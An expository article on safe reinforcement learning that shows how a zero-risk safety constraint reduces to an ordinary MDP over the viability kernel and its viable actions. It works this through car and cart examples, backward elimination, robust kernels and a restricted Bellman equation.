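# Safe reinforcement learning as an unconstrained problem on a restricted set of states and actions

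## Safe learning as a constrained problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid certain failures, such as a crash or a fall. Researchers usually write this requirement as a constraint on the agent's behaviour, which makes the learning problem harder. When failure must never happen, the constraint holds automatically if the agent starts where failure is still avoidable and can choose only actions that keep it avoidable, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies.

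### The vocabulary, with a car

Consider a car rolling towards a parked lorry. Time runs in steps of one second, and distances are in car lengths. The *state* contains everything that affects what happens next, which here is the gap to the lorry and the car's speed. At each step the driver, who is the agent, picks an *action*, which is to raise the speed by one length per second, hold it, or lower it by one. The car then moves at the new speed. A *transition* is the move from one state to the next. For example, with a gap of 4 and a speed of 2, holding the speed leads to a gap of 2 and a speed of 2. On a wet road the same action might lead to several next states, each with some probability. A decision problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and action is a Markov decision process (MDP).

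A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward*; for the car, let it be the distance covered in that second. The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all rewards to come, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how quickly future rewards lose weight. If the rewards are bounded, their discounted sum is finite even over an infinite future.

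The *value function* v gives, for each state, the highest return that any policy can obtain from there. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

v(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ],

where s′ is the state that follows s under action a (with random transitions, v(s′) becomes an average over the possible next states). The equation breaks one decision about an endless future into many decisions about a single step. An agent that knows v needs only to compare, for each action, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the place where the action leads. A large family of algorithms estimates v from observed transitions and then acts on the estimate.

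These are some of the driver's options when γ = 0.9, the gap is 4 and the speed is 2. A collision ends the ride, so the driver receives no further reward.

| Actions | Lengths covered, second by second | Return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up, then anything | 3, 1 | 3.90 | Collision |
| Hold, hold | 2, 2 | 3.80 | Collision |
| Hold, brake, hold, brake | 2, 1, 1 | 3.71 | Stops behind the lorry |
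| Brake, speed up, brake, brake | 1, 2, 1 | 3.61 | Stops behind the lorry |

Driving into the lorry earns the most reward, so an algorithm that solves this problem correctly will crash the car. This happens because the reward depends only on distance, and distance covered now is worth more than distance covered later.

### The safe control problem

The *failure set* is the set of states that the system must never enter. For the car, these are the collisions. The safe control problem is to maximise the expected return over the policies that never lead the system into the failure set. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) states the problem in this form for deterministic transitions. It draws starting states only from those where a safe policy exists, because otherwise no policy could satisfy the constraint. The driver's solution is to hold and then brake, for a return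 of 3.71, which is 0.19 less than that of the best unsafe plan.

In practice, many engineers leave out the constraint and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent fails. This was mostly a heuristic. Massiani and colleagues wrote their article because it was unclear when a penalty makes the best policy safe and whether it makes that policy worse at the original task.

### Safe in the end, or safe throughout

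The problem as stated requires the final policy to be safe but does not restrict how the agent learns it. An agent can crash a thousand times in a simulator and still end up with a policy that never crashes. On a physical machine, crashes during learning matter too, so every policy the agent tries must also avoid failure, which is a much stronger requirement. Massiani and colleagues examine whether the optimal policy is safe and leave methods that guarantee safety at every iteration of learning to other work.

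Safety during learning is hard because the agent finds out what an action does by taking it, and before the first attempt it may be unable to tell a harmless action from a disastrous one. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, add that failures are also a poor way to learn. A fallen robot may be damaged, someone has to reset it, and the fall often gives little information about which direction the policy should change in. Their method estimates from samples, without a model of the system, how many safe actions each state offers. It considerably reduces failures while the robot learns, but they can guarantee safety only after the estimate has converged, and they recommend the method for systems whose failures are "costly but not critical".

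Guaranteeing that the first trial is safe requires prior knowledge, such as a model of the dynamics, or a region known to be safe together with an assumption that neighbouring states behave alike. The guarantee is only as good as that knowledge, a point Heim and colleagues take from earlier work on learning to fly quadcopters.

Control engineers traditionally judge a controller by whether the system converges to an equilibrium. In his doctoral thesis *Viability in State-Action Space* (2020), Heim prefers to ask whether the system can avoid a set of failure states, because one can rarely guarantee convergence while a robot is still learning.

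### Why constraints complicate learning

Each step has its own reward, but whether an action is safe also depends on what can happen in later steps. With a gap of 4 and a speed of 2, speeding up causes no collision in that second, but it leaves the car one length from the lorry at a speed of 3, where even full braking comes too late. Holding the speed is safe if the driver brakes next, but leads to a crash if the driver holds again. An agent that refuses only actions that cause immediate failure can therefore still crash. Massiani and colleagues make the general point that staying outside the failure set at each step is not enough, because failure is already unavoidable from some states outside it.

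Looking further ahead helps, but it is not obvious how far is enough. The car needs 3 lengths to stop from a speed of 3, and 45 from a speed of 10. Model-predictive control plans a finite stretch of the future, replans at every step, and enforces the constraint only along that stretch. As Massiani and colleagues note, it needs additional conditions to guarantee safety, and how the planner scores the end of the stretch plays an important part.

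Safe Bayesian optimisation instead judges whole controllers. It tests different parameter settings and infers from the results which untested settings are probably safe. Heim and colleagues object that this treats safety as a property of the settings alone, so that one trial has no effect on the safety of the next. This approach is hard to apply when the same setting is safe in some states and dangerous in others. For example, a car that always brakes at a fixed distance from an obstacle may stop in time at low speed but not at high speed.

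Constraints also do not fit standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which maximise a single quantity and return any policy that achieves the maximum, safe or not. A constraint adds a second quantity that must stay within bounds while the first is maximised, and the Bellman equation above has no term for it.

The usual framework for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent maximises expected return while keeping expected cumulative cost at or below a limit d. For safety, the cost can be set to 1 on entering the failure set and 0 otherwise, with the same discounting as the reward. A policy that never fails then has a total cost of 0, and one that fails at step t has a cost of γᵗ. Setting d = 0 therefore expresses the safe control problem, while a positive d allows some failure. With a *Lagrange multiplier* λ ≥ 0, the agent maximises the return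 minus λ × (cost − d), and an outer procedure raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The car that speeds up collides at step 2, so its cost is 0.9² = 0.81. With d = 0 and λ = 0.3, its score drops from 3.90 to about 3.66, below the safe plan's 3.71.

Multipliers do not turn every CMDP into an ordinary MDP. The best policies of a CMDP are generally stochastic, and Massiani and colleagues conclude that a value function cannot yield such policies. CMDPs with a constraint limit of zero are an exception.

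### Removing the constraint

At speed v the car needs v(v − 1)/2 lengths to stop. We remove every state with less room than that, and then every action that leads to a removed state. With a gap of 4 and a speed of 2, the car can still hold its speed or brake, but it can't speed up. With a gap of 2 at the same speed, it can only brake. The driver can now choose any remaining action in each remaining state, independently of the choices in other states, and the car cannot hit the lorry. The problem is now a smaller, ordinary MDP, and maximising distance gives 3.71 without a cost function or a multiplier. The work now lies in finding which states and actions to remove, which takes one line of arithmetic for this car but can be very difficult for a real machine.

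The mathematics of the remaining states predates its use in reinforcement learning. It comes from viability theory, which dates from 1976, with much of it developed by the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, and which studies systems that must stay within given bounds. Aubin (1999), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, calls a set viable if, from each of its points, at least one possible evolution of the system stays inside, and invariant if all of them do. Viability suits an agent that can choose its actions, because the agent needs only one evolution that stays inside. The *viability kernel* of a set consists of the points from which at least one evolution remains in the set.

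Aubin builds on a theorem that Nagumo proved in 1942 for systems that follow a differential equation. An evolution can start at any point of a closed set and stay inside for at least some time if and only if the velocity at every point is tangent to the set or directed into it. The theorem thus replaces a condition on whole trajectories with a condition on single points, as crossing out does for the car. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, apply the theory to engineering, with a chapter on robotics that covers the safe flight envelope of aircraft and path planning for an underwater vehicle.

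A set of states alone does not tell an agent what to do, and research on legged robots added the actions. Zaytsev, Wolfslag and Ruina, in *The Boundaries of Walking Stability* (2018), studied two simple models of walking. The state in both is the speed of the hip in the middle of a step. The controls are the push-off and the length of the next step in one model, and the duration and length of the next step in the other. They computed all combinations of state and controls after which the robot can avoid falling for a given number of steps if it then acts as well as possible. These combinations form regions in the joint space of states and controls, and a robot farther from the edge of a region tolerates larger errors.

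Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, applied the idea to models of running on a springy leg, where the action is the angle at which the leg lands. Their results show why it is useful to track actions as well as states. A leg with a linear spring and a leg with a nonlinear one had the same viable states, but the nonlinear leg had many more viable pairs of state and action, which gave a controller more freedom. Heim and Spröwitz also stated a condition that the later reduction depends on, which is that a policy must choose only from the viable pairs to avoid failure forever from every viable state. They wanted to compare robot designs before choosing a controller or an objective, so they defined their sets without a reward, and the same restriction can therefore be used with any task.

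Massiani and colleagues connected these sets with optimisation. Their article is mainly about penalties, but a short subsection on CMDPs considers the case where the permitted risk of failure is zero. Trajectories must then stay inside the viability kernel, so the safe control problem becomes an unconstrained MDP whose states are those in the kernel and whose actions in each state are those that keep the system there. Their proofs assume deterministic transitions. For random transitions, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) requires a safe policy to avoid failure with probability one.

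## The states and actions from which failure can be avoided

For the car, a formula for the stopping distance determined which states to remove. Few systems have such a formula, so the general method needs definitions that fit any system and a procedure that uses only the transitions. The example below is a version of the car small enough to work out by hand.

### A cart near an edge

A cart rolls across a table towards an edge. Its state is a pair (d, v), where d is the number of cells between the cart and the edge, from 0 to 4, and v is its speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step. There are 20 states. The agent can brake, hold or speed up, which changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1. The speed cannot leave its range, so braking at speed 0 and speeding up at speed 3 have no effect. The cart then moves at the new speed, and d falls by that amount. If d would drop below 0, the cart goes over the edge,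 which is the only failure. Three actions in each of the 20 states give 60 state-action pairs.

As with the car, checking only the next state is not enough. If the cart holds its speed in (2, 2), it reaches (0, 2) and is still on the table, but braking then only reduces its speed to 1, so it falls.

### Viable and unviable states

In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) assume that the failure set S_F is absorbing, which means that a system that enters it stays there and can take no more actions. The cart fits this assumption because nothing follows the fall. *Viability of Future Actions* also covers failures after which the system continues. In that article, an action in a failed state may lead back to safety, and a failed state can even count as viable because the definition of the kernel ignores the starting state. In what follows,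 failed states always lie outside the kernel.

The *viability kernel* S_V is the set of states from which some policy avoids the failure set forever:

S_V = { s : some policy that starts in s never enters S_F }

If transitions are random, "never" failing means avoiding failure with probability one. An *unviable state* is a state outside the kernel. It need not be a failure state itself, and (0, 2) is not one. If transitions are deterministic, the system fails within finitely many steps from an unviable state, whatever the agent does. If they are random, the agent may avoid failure by chance, but every policy has a positive probability of failure.

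Massiani, Heim and Trimpe define the kernel without mentioning trajectories, as the largest set of non-failed states in which every state has an action that keeps the system inside the set. This condition can be checked for any candidate set, so the definition is not circular. Many sets meet the condition. The set containing only the state (4, 0) does, since a standing cart can brake and stay where it is, and so does the set of the five states with speed 0.

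The two definitions agree. If a set passes the test, an agent inside it can always pick an action that keeps it inside, so it can avoid failure forever, and the whole set belongs to the kernel. The kernel also passes the test, because a policy that avoids failure forever from s still avoids it after the first step, so every state that can follow its first action is also viable.

### Viable actions and control constraints

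The *viable set* Q_V adds the actions:

Q_V = { (s, a) : s is in S_V, and every possible next state is in S_V }

The *viable actions* A_V(s) are the actions that Q_V allows in state s. In (2, 2), for example, braking is viable but holding is not.

The *projection* of a set of state-action pairs onto states is the set of states that appear in at least one of the pairs. The projection of Q_V is exactly S_V. Q_V contains only pairs taken in viable states, so no other state can appear in its projection. Every viable state s does appear, because some policy avoids failure forever from s, and any action a that this policy uses in s can lead only to viable states. Otherwise the policy could fail. The pair (s, a) therefore belongs to Q_V. This means that an agent in a viable state always has at least one viable action, and taking it leads to another viable state, so choosing only viable pairs is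 sufficient for safety as well as necessary.

The agent can avoid failure without using all of Q_V. A *control constraint* is any set of state-action pairs in which every pair leads to a state that also has an action in the set. An agent that starts in the projection of such a set and picks only from the set always has an action to take and never fails. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) uses the same definition for random transitions and calls the set *closed*. Every next state with a positive probability, however small, must have an action in the set.

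Any union of control constraints is again a control constraint. Each pair in the union comes from one of the sets, so its next states have an action in that set, and hence in the union. The union of all control constraints is therefore the largest one, and it equals Q_V. An agent can follow any control constraint forever, so every state in the constraint's projection is viable. The constraint's pairs lead only to these states, so the constraint lies inside Q_V. Q_V is itself a control constraint because its projection is S_V.

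Unlike their union, the intersection of two control constraints may not be a control constraint. Suppose one engineer allows the cart to brake in (1, 1) and in (1, 0), and another allows it to brake in (1, 1) and hold in (1, 0). Each set is a control constraint, because braking in (1, 1) leads to (1, 0), where the cart can then stand forever. The intersection contains only braking in (1, 1), so it allows no action in (1, 0), the state that braking leads to.

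The same example shows that a subset of the viable set need not be a control constraint, because the agent can get stuck even if every pair in the subset is viable. Heim and colleagues define a *safe level set* as the pairs that lead to states with more than λ viable actions. They write that an agent can maintain such a level indefinitely, but this does not follow from the definition. For example, a state may have two viable actions that both lead to a state with only one. For λ = 1, a pair that leads to the first state belongs to the level set, but on arrival the agent has no pair from the level set to choose. The level holds forever only if the level set is also a control constraint.

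### Finding the sets by backward elimination

To find Q_V, list every pair of a non-failed state and an action, and then work backwards from failure:

1. Remove every pair that can lead to a failed state or to a removed state.
2. Remove every state that has no pairs left.
3. If step 2 removed anything, return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

Heim and Spröwitz ran this procedure on a grid of 800 by 800 pairs for each of their running models. For the cart, it takes three rounds.

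| Round | Pairs removed | States removed | Pairs left | States left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 60 | 20 |
| 1 | 18, which fail at once | (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 3) | 42 | 17 |
| 2 | 9, which lead to those three states | (2, 3) | 33 | 16 |
| 3 | none | none | 33 | 16 |

The first round does not remove the state (2, 3), because braking keeps the cart on the table for one more step. But braking leads to (0, 2), which the first round removed, so the second round removes (2, 3). The third round removes nothing, because the cart would have to start five cells from the edge to arrive in (2, 3), and the table is not that long.

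The next table gives the viable actions in each remaining state (B for brake, H for hold, S for speed up).

| | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | B, H | B, H, S | B, H, S | B, H, S | B, H, S |
| v = 1 | B | B, H | B, H | B, H, S | B, H, S |
| v = 2 | unviable | B | B | B, H | B, H |
| v = 3 | unviable | unviable | unviable | B | B |

The 16 viable states have 48 state-action pairs, of which 33 are viable. Of the other 15, seven send the cart over the edge immediately, and eight move it to an unviable state, from which it cannot avoid going over later. A check that looks only one step ahead would rule out only the first seven.

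The table also shows which further restrictions are harmless. In (2, 2) the only viable action is to brake. If a designer forbids it, the other 32 pairs are still viable, but three of them lead to (2, 2), where the cart now has no permitted action. Running the elimination again removes those three pairs and the state (4, 3), whose only viable pair was among them. That leaves 29 pairs and 14 states. Forbidding the cart to speed up anywhere removes six pairs but no states, and the remaining 27 pairs form a control constraint. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe state the general rule that one can delete pairs from a control constraint as long as every state in it keeps at least one. A rule that always brakes uses only 16 pairs, one for each viable state, and is safe from all of those states.

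With finitely many states and actions, the procedure must end, because every round except the last removes at least one state. Two observations show that it ends at Q_V.

The procedure never removes a pair from any control constraint, including the largest, Q_V. Suppose that all the pairs in a control constraint C remain so far. Each state in the projection of C then still has a pair, so it remains too. Pairs in C lead only to these states, so step 1 does not remove any pair in C.

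The procedure also removes every pair outside Q_V. When it stops, the remaining pairs lead only to remaining states, and each of those states has at least one pair left. The remaining pairs therefore form a control constraint, so they all lie in Q_V.

The intermediate sets have a meaning of their own. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the elimination in terms of states:

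K₀ = the non-failed states

Kₖ₊₁ = the states in Kₖ that have an action leading into Kₖ with probability one

Kₖ contains the states from which the agent can avoid failure for the next k steps. The cart's sets have 20, 17 and 16 states and then stay the same, so a cart that can survive two steps can survive forever. If the table is long enough, a cart with a top speed of v has to look v − 1 steps ahead, or nine steps for a top speed of 10. The elimination finds this number, whereas a planner with a fixed horizon needs it as an input.

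This argument can fail when there are infinitely many states or actions. Suppose that in some state the agent picks any whole number n and then survives for exactly n steps. It can survive for any given number of steps, so no round removes the state, yet no choice avoids failure forever. Wang and Zhang rule out such cases by assuming that the non-failed states form a closed set, that the set of actions is closed and bounded, and that the transition probabilities vary continuously. The sets Kₖ then shrink towards the kernel, but may not reach it in a finite number of rounds.

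Stopping this outside-in method early may give an unsafe set. After one round, the cart's 17 remaining states still include (2, 3), from which it falls. *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets* (2022), which deals with linear systems, compares this method with one that works from the inside out. The second method starts from a set in which the system is known to be able to stay, and repeatedly adds the states from which one action leads into the set. One can stop it at any point and still have a safe set. For the cart, one can start with the five standing states, and the set grows to 10, 14 and finally 16 states. Unfinished runs of the two methods together bracket the kernel, as *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) notes in a quite different application. Any set in which the system can stay is a lower approximation of the kernel, and the set of states from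 which it can last until time k is an upper one.

### Sets that resemble the kernel

The kernel is easy to confuse with the set of states that have not failed. In robot navigation, checking only the robot's distance from obstacles makes this mistake. Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that such a check ignores the robot's speed and orientation and the obstacle's movement.

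How much the two sets differ depends on the system. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, computed the kernel for miniature race cars that have to stay on a track. On a grid of the car's position, heading and current combination of constant velocities, only about 35% of the points on the track were viable. In the running models of Heim and Spröwitz, nearly all the pairs that avoid immediate failure were viable, except in unusual corner cases. A one-step check would therefore have worked quite well for the runner but been useless for the race car. Finding out which case applies requires computing or estimating the kernel.

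People sometimes use a second set in place of the kernel, the states from which the system can reach a goal. Heim and colleagues remark that the two sets often coincide in practice. They coincide for the cart if the goal is to come to rest anywhere on the table, and the inside-out run above found exactly those states. But the match depends on the goal. If the cart has to come to rest four cells from the edge, it can do so only from (4, 0) and (4, 1), because d never grows. It cannot reach the goal from the other 14 viable states, though it can still stay safe. Heim and colleagues give the example of a walking robot that can avoid falling indefinitely but cannot reach its destination because obstacles block every path.

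Conversely, a system may be able to reach its goal from a state where it can't avoid failing afterwards. If the goal is d = 0 at any speed, a cart in (2, 3) reaches it by braking, but it arrives in (0, 2) and falls on the next step.

*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) describes the kernel as the complement of a backward reachable set. Here the target is failure, so the backward reachable set contains the states from which the system fails even under the best possible control. The term can be confusing because the set excludes states from which failure is possible but avoidable. For example, a cart in (4, 0) can reach the edge if it keeps speeding up, but it can also avoid the edge, so the state is viable.

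Some definitions of safety require that the agent can always go back, in addition to viability. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety through ergodicity, which means that a suitable policy can eventually reach any state from any other. Roderick and colleagues separate the two requirements by defining *communicating* sets in addition to closed sets. A communicating set is a closed set whose states can all reach one another without leaving the set. Roderick and colleagues require a way back because an agent could otherwise be stuck with poor rewards forever on a "safe island", a region it can safely enter and stay in but cannot safely leave.

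The kernel can contain states from which the system can avoid failure but cannot return to other states in the kernel. Heim and colleagues illustrate this with a toy spaceship that hovers above the ground and has to avoid crashing. Three of its five states are viable, but from the lowest of the three the ship can no longer climb back to the other two, and only one action keeps it in the air. The cart is a more extreme case because it can never move back toward where it started. If it starts at rest in (4, 0) and must always be able to return there, it can never move, even though it could roll all the way to the edge and stop without leaving the kernel.

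*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested both requirements, safety and the ability to return, on a rover exploring the area around a crater. A version that ignored the ability to return soon reached a spot from which no safe path led to its next target. A version that considered only the ability to return, and not safety, treated every state as reachable. The paper concludes that an explorer needs both. The definition of the kernel can still leave out the ability to return, which is useful for learning but does not affect whether the system fails. A designer who wants to ensure that the system can return can use a smaller control constraint inside Q_V.

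Some papers use the word "kernel" for a weaker guarantee. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a state is viable if some policy keeps the system safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. For the cart, with T = 1 and δ = 0, this definition gives the 17 states of the first elimination round, including (2, 3). This set is easier to estimate from data, but an agent that stays safe for T steps may then have no safe action left.

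### The robust kernel

The cart so far has done exactly what the agent told it to. Real systems meet disturbances such as wind, slippery ground or errors in the model. A *disturbance* w enters the transition as a third input, next to the state and the action:

s′ = f(s, a, w), with w in a known set W

The *robust kernel* is the set of states from which some policy avoids failure forever, whatever values in W the disturbance takes at each step. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines its largest safe set this way. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) treats the problem as a game in which the agent tries to stay safe and an opponent picks the disturbances. The robust kernel is then the set of starting states from which the agent can win.

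The elimination needs no new steps, because step 1 already removes a pair if any of its possible next states is bad. Suppose the table is slippery, so that a moving cart may skid one cell farther than its speed, while a stationary cart does not move. In (1, 2), the cart can brake to speed 1, but if it skids, it moves two cells and falls. The first round now removes five states instead of three. The second removes (3, 3) and (4, 3), because braking in either can lead to (1, 2). The robust kernel has 13 states, and 24 of their 39 pairs are viable. The cart may no longer travel at speed 3 anywhere on the table, and at speed 2 it must brake immediately.

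Whether failure can be avoided may depend on whether the controller knows the disturbance before it acts. Suppose a rock may fall to the left or right of a robot, which has to dodge to the other side. The robot is always safe if it sees the rock before it moves, but if it has to commit first, no action works against both possibilities. Liniger and Lygeros distinguish the *discriminating kernel*, where the controller knows the current disturbance when it acts, from the *leadership kernel*, where it does not. They use the discriminating kernel to allow for the error of their grid, because the disturbance there represents the car's position within its grid cell, which the controller can measure.

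A reinforcement learning agent usually has to act before it knows what will happen. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reflects this in its definitions by letting the opponent choose the disturbance after seeing both the state and the action. The viable set in this report follows the same order, since a state-action pair belongs to it only if every possible next state is viable.

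The robust and probability-one definitions give the same kernel when there are finitely many states and disturbances, and every disturbance has a positive probability at every step. If an action can lead to an unviable state with positive probability, then failure has positive probability too. The kernel doesn't depend on how small that probability is, so a skid that happens once in a million steps removes the same three states from the cart's kernel as one that happens every other step. With continuous disturbances the two definitions can differ, because a single value of the disturbance may have probability zero, and only the robust definition takes that value into account.

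The guarantee does not cover real disturbances that W leaves out. But if W is too large, there may be no safe states left. Suppose the disturbance could also push a standing cart one cell towards the edge at every step. The opponent would then push the cart off the table from any starting state, and the robust kernel would be empty.

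## Why no constraint remains inside the viable set

The safe control problem and the restricted problem have the same rewards and transitions, but they exclude failure in different ways. The safe control problem offers every action and rejects the policies that can fail. The restricted problem offers only the viable actions in each viable state and accepts every policy. The highest return is nevertheless the same in both, for the following reasons:

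1. A policy that starts in the kernel is safe exactly when it chooses only viable actions in the states it visits.
2. This condition applies to each state separately, so the agent can combine viable choices in any way.
3. Every viable action leads to a state that again has viable actions.
4. What remains is an ordinary MDP with state space S_V and, in each state s, the actions A_V(s).

Massiani and colleagues assumed deterministic transitions, but the result also holds for random ones, and the proof is short.

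### Safe policies choose only viable actions

The *support* of an action is the set of next states it leads to with positive probability. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls an action safe if its support lies inside the viability kernel. These safe actions are the viable actions A_V(s). The paper calls a policy admissible if, in every state of the kernel, it gives positive probability only to safe actions.

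If a policy starts in the kernel and chooses only viable actions, the probability of leaving the kernel is zero at each step. These probabilities sum to zero even over infinitely many steps, so the probability that the system ever fails is zero.

Suppose the policy sometimes chooses an action that is not viable. For example, it reaches some viable state with probability 0.1, picks such an action there with probability 0.1, and the action leads to an unviable state with probability 0.1. The system then reaches an unviable state with probability at least 0.001. Every policy has a positive probability of failure from an unviable state, so the overall probability of failure is also positive. The policy therefore violates the zero-risk constraint, however small that probability is.

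If the backward elimination removes a state in round k, then each of that state's actions can lead to failure or to a state removed in an earlier round. The agent therefore has a positive probability of failing within k steps under any policy, including one that depends on past states and actions.

The words "in the states it visits" matter when the starting state is fixed. A cart that starts at rest in (4, 0) cannot reach (4, 3), because it has to move to gain speed. A policy whose only unsafe choice is to speed up in (4, 3) is therefore safe when the cart starts in (4, 0), although the restricted problem excludes it. Excluding it does not lower the achievable return, because the same policy with braking in (4, 3) earns the same return from (4, 0) and is also safe when the cart starts in (4, 3).

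### Choices in different states are independent

In the opening example, holding the speed was safe only if the driver braked next, so the safety of one action seemed to depend on another. The restricted problem doesn't need this condition, because braking is the only action available in the next state.

The constraint splits into a separate condition on each step because costs cannot be negative. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) describe safety with a damage signal, which is 1 if a transition causes harm and 0 otherwise. In the strictest version of their problem, the expected total damage must not exceed zero. A sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if each of them is zero, so the expected damage must be zero at every step. A policy is then safe if and only if it gives zero probability to every state-action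 pair on a list of forbidden pairs. If the limit were positive, risk taken in one state would use up part of the allowance for the others, so the choices in different states would no longer be independent.

For the cart, we can count the safe deterministic policies by multiplying the numbers of viable actions in the 16 viable states, which gives 23,328. Without the restriction, there are 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, ways to assign one of three actions to each of these states. Only the 23,328 are safe from every viable state.

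The agent can also switch between these policies at any time or choose among viable actions at random. A learning algorithm does both, since it changes its policy as it gathers data and tries actions to see what they do. It can do so without ever failing if it knows the viable set before it starts and stays inside it.

### Viable actions never run out

In the viable set, a permitted action never leads the agent to a state where it has no permitted actions, because every state in the kernel has a viable action.

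A cruder restriction can lack this property. Suppose a designer forbids only the 18 pairs that send the cart over the edge immediately. The cart may then speed up in (2, 1) and reach (0, 2), where all three actions cause a fall. The designer has forbidden all three, so the agent has no action to choose and the decision problem is not properly defined.

Any control constraint avoids this dead end. An engineer who knows only a control constraint smaller than the viable set can therefore still restrict the agent to it and obtain an ordinary MDP in which every policy is safe. The best policy in that MDP may have a lower return than the best safe policy overall, because the smaller set excludes some safe policies.

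### The restricted Bellman equation

The value function of the restricted problem satisfies

V(s) = max over a in A_V(s) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], for every s in S_V.

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over the possible next states. The equation differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in which states and actions it includes. Both sides are defined because each viable state has at least one viable action and V has a value in every state that such an action can lead to.

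To solve the equation, one can start with any guess V and compute the right-hand side for each state, which gives a new guess TV. We write ‖V − W‖ for the largest difference between two guesses V and W in any state. T is a *contraction*, which means that applying it to any two guesses shrinks this difference by at least a fixed factor.

To see this, take a state s and let a be the best action in s according to V. The same action is available under W, though another may be better there. The reward r(s, a) therefore cancels in the comparison:

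(TV)(s) − (TW)(s) ≤ γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ V(s′) − W(s′) ] ≤ γ ‖V − W‖

The last step holds because an average of differences cannot exceed the largest of them. Swapping V and W gives the same bound in the other direction, so

‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ ‖V − W‖.

The equation then has exactly one bounded solution V*, by Banach's fixed-point theorem, and applying T repeatedly to any bounded guess converges to it. If every reward lies between −R and R, the values lie between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ). If the first guess is zero, the error after k rounds is at most γᵏR/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and R = 3, this bound is 30 at the start and about 0.15 after 50 rounds.

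It remains to show that V* is the best return that a safe policy can earn. Take any policy that chooses only viable actions, including one that randomises or remembers the past. According to the equation, the reward for one step plus the discounted expected value of the next state never exceeds the value of the current state. Applying this n times gives

E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₙ₋₁ ] + γⁿ E[ V*(sₙ) ] ≤ V*(s₀).

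As n grows, the second term goes to zero because V* is bounded. Therefore, no safe policy can earn more than V*(s₀). A policy that picks a maximising action in every state makes the inequality an equality at each step, so it earns exactly V*(s₀).

This policy is *deterministic*, because it always picks one particular action in a given state, and *stationary*, because that choice does not change with time. The argument does not depend on the initial state, so the same policy is optimal from every viable state, and also when the initial state is drawn from any probability distribution over viable states. Massiani and colleagues point out that CMDPs do not have these properties in general.

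A best action may not exist if there are infinitely many actions. Suppose a robot faces a wall one metre away, touching the wall counts as failure, and the reward is the distance covered in a single move. Any distance under one metre is safe, but there is always a longer safe distance, so none is best. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, who look for the viable action nearest to the one a given controller would take, avoid this case by assuming that the viable set is closed. Oh and colleagues instead state their optimality result for policies whose return is within some ε > 0 of the best. Neither precaution is necessary with finitely many actions.

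### The cart's best safe plan

Let the cart's reward be its new speed in each step, with a discount factor of 0.9. In the step in which it goes over the edge, it still receives the reward, and then the rewards stop. The restricted Bellman equation gives these values for the 16 viable states:

| | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2.71 | 3.61 |
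| v = 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2.90 | 3.71 |
| v = 2 | unviable | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2.90 | 3.71 |
| v = 3 | unviable | unviable | unviable | 2.90 | 3.71 |

One can fill in the table from the edge backwards. At d = 0 the cart can only stop or stand, so the value is 0. In (1, 2) it has to brake to speed 1, which earns 1 and takes it to (0, 1). In (3, 1) it has three options:

- Braking earns nothing now and leads to (3, 0), for a return of 0.9 × 2.71 = 2.44.
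- Holding earns 1 and leads to (2, 1), for a return of 1 + 0.9 × 1.90 = 2.71.
- Speeding up earns 2 and leads to (1, 2), for a return of 2 + 0.9 × 1.00 = 2.90.

Speeding up is best, so from (4, 0) the cart speeds up twice and then brakes twice. It moves at speeds 1, 2, 1 and 0 and stops in the last cell before the edge. Its return is 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 3.61. If we start from a guess of zero everywhere and apply the Bellman equation repeatedly, we get 1, 2.80 and 3.61 for (4, 0), and all the values in the table are final after three rounds. The value of (4, 2) is 3.71, the same as for the driver in the opening example, who had the same gap and speed.

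Without the restriction, the best plan from (4, 0) is to move at speeds 1, 1, 2 and 3, for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 1.62 + 2.19 = 5.71. The first two actions are viable, but the third, speeding up in (2, 1), is not. The cart is still on the table after the third action and goes over the edge with the fourth. No safe policy has a return above 3.61, so safety lowers the best possible return by 2.10, and changing the algorithm cannot reduce this loss.

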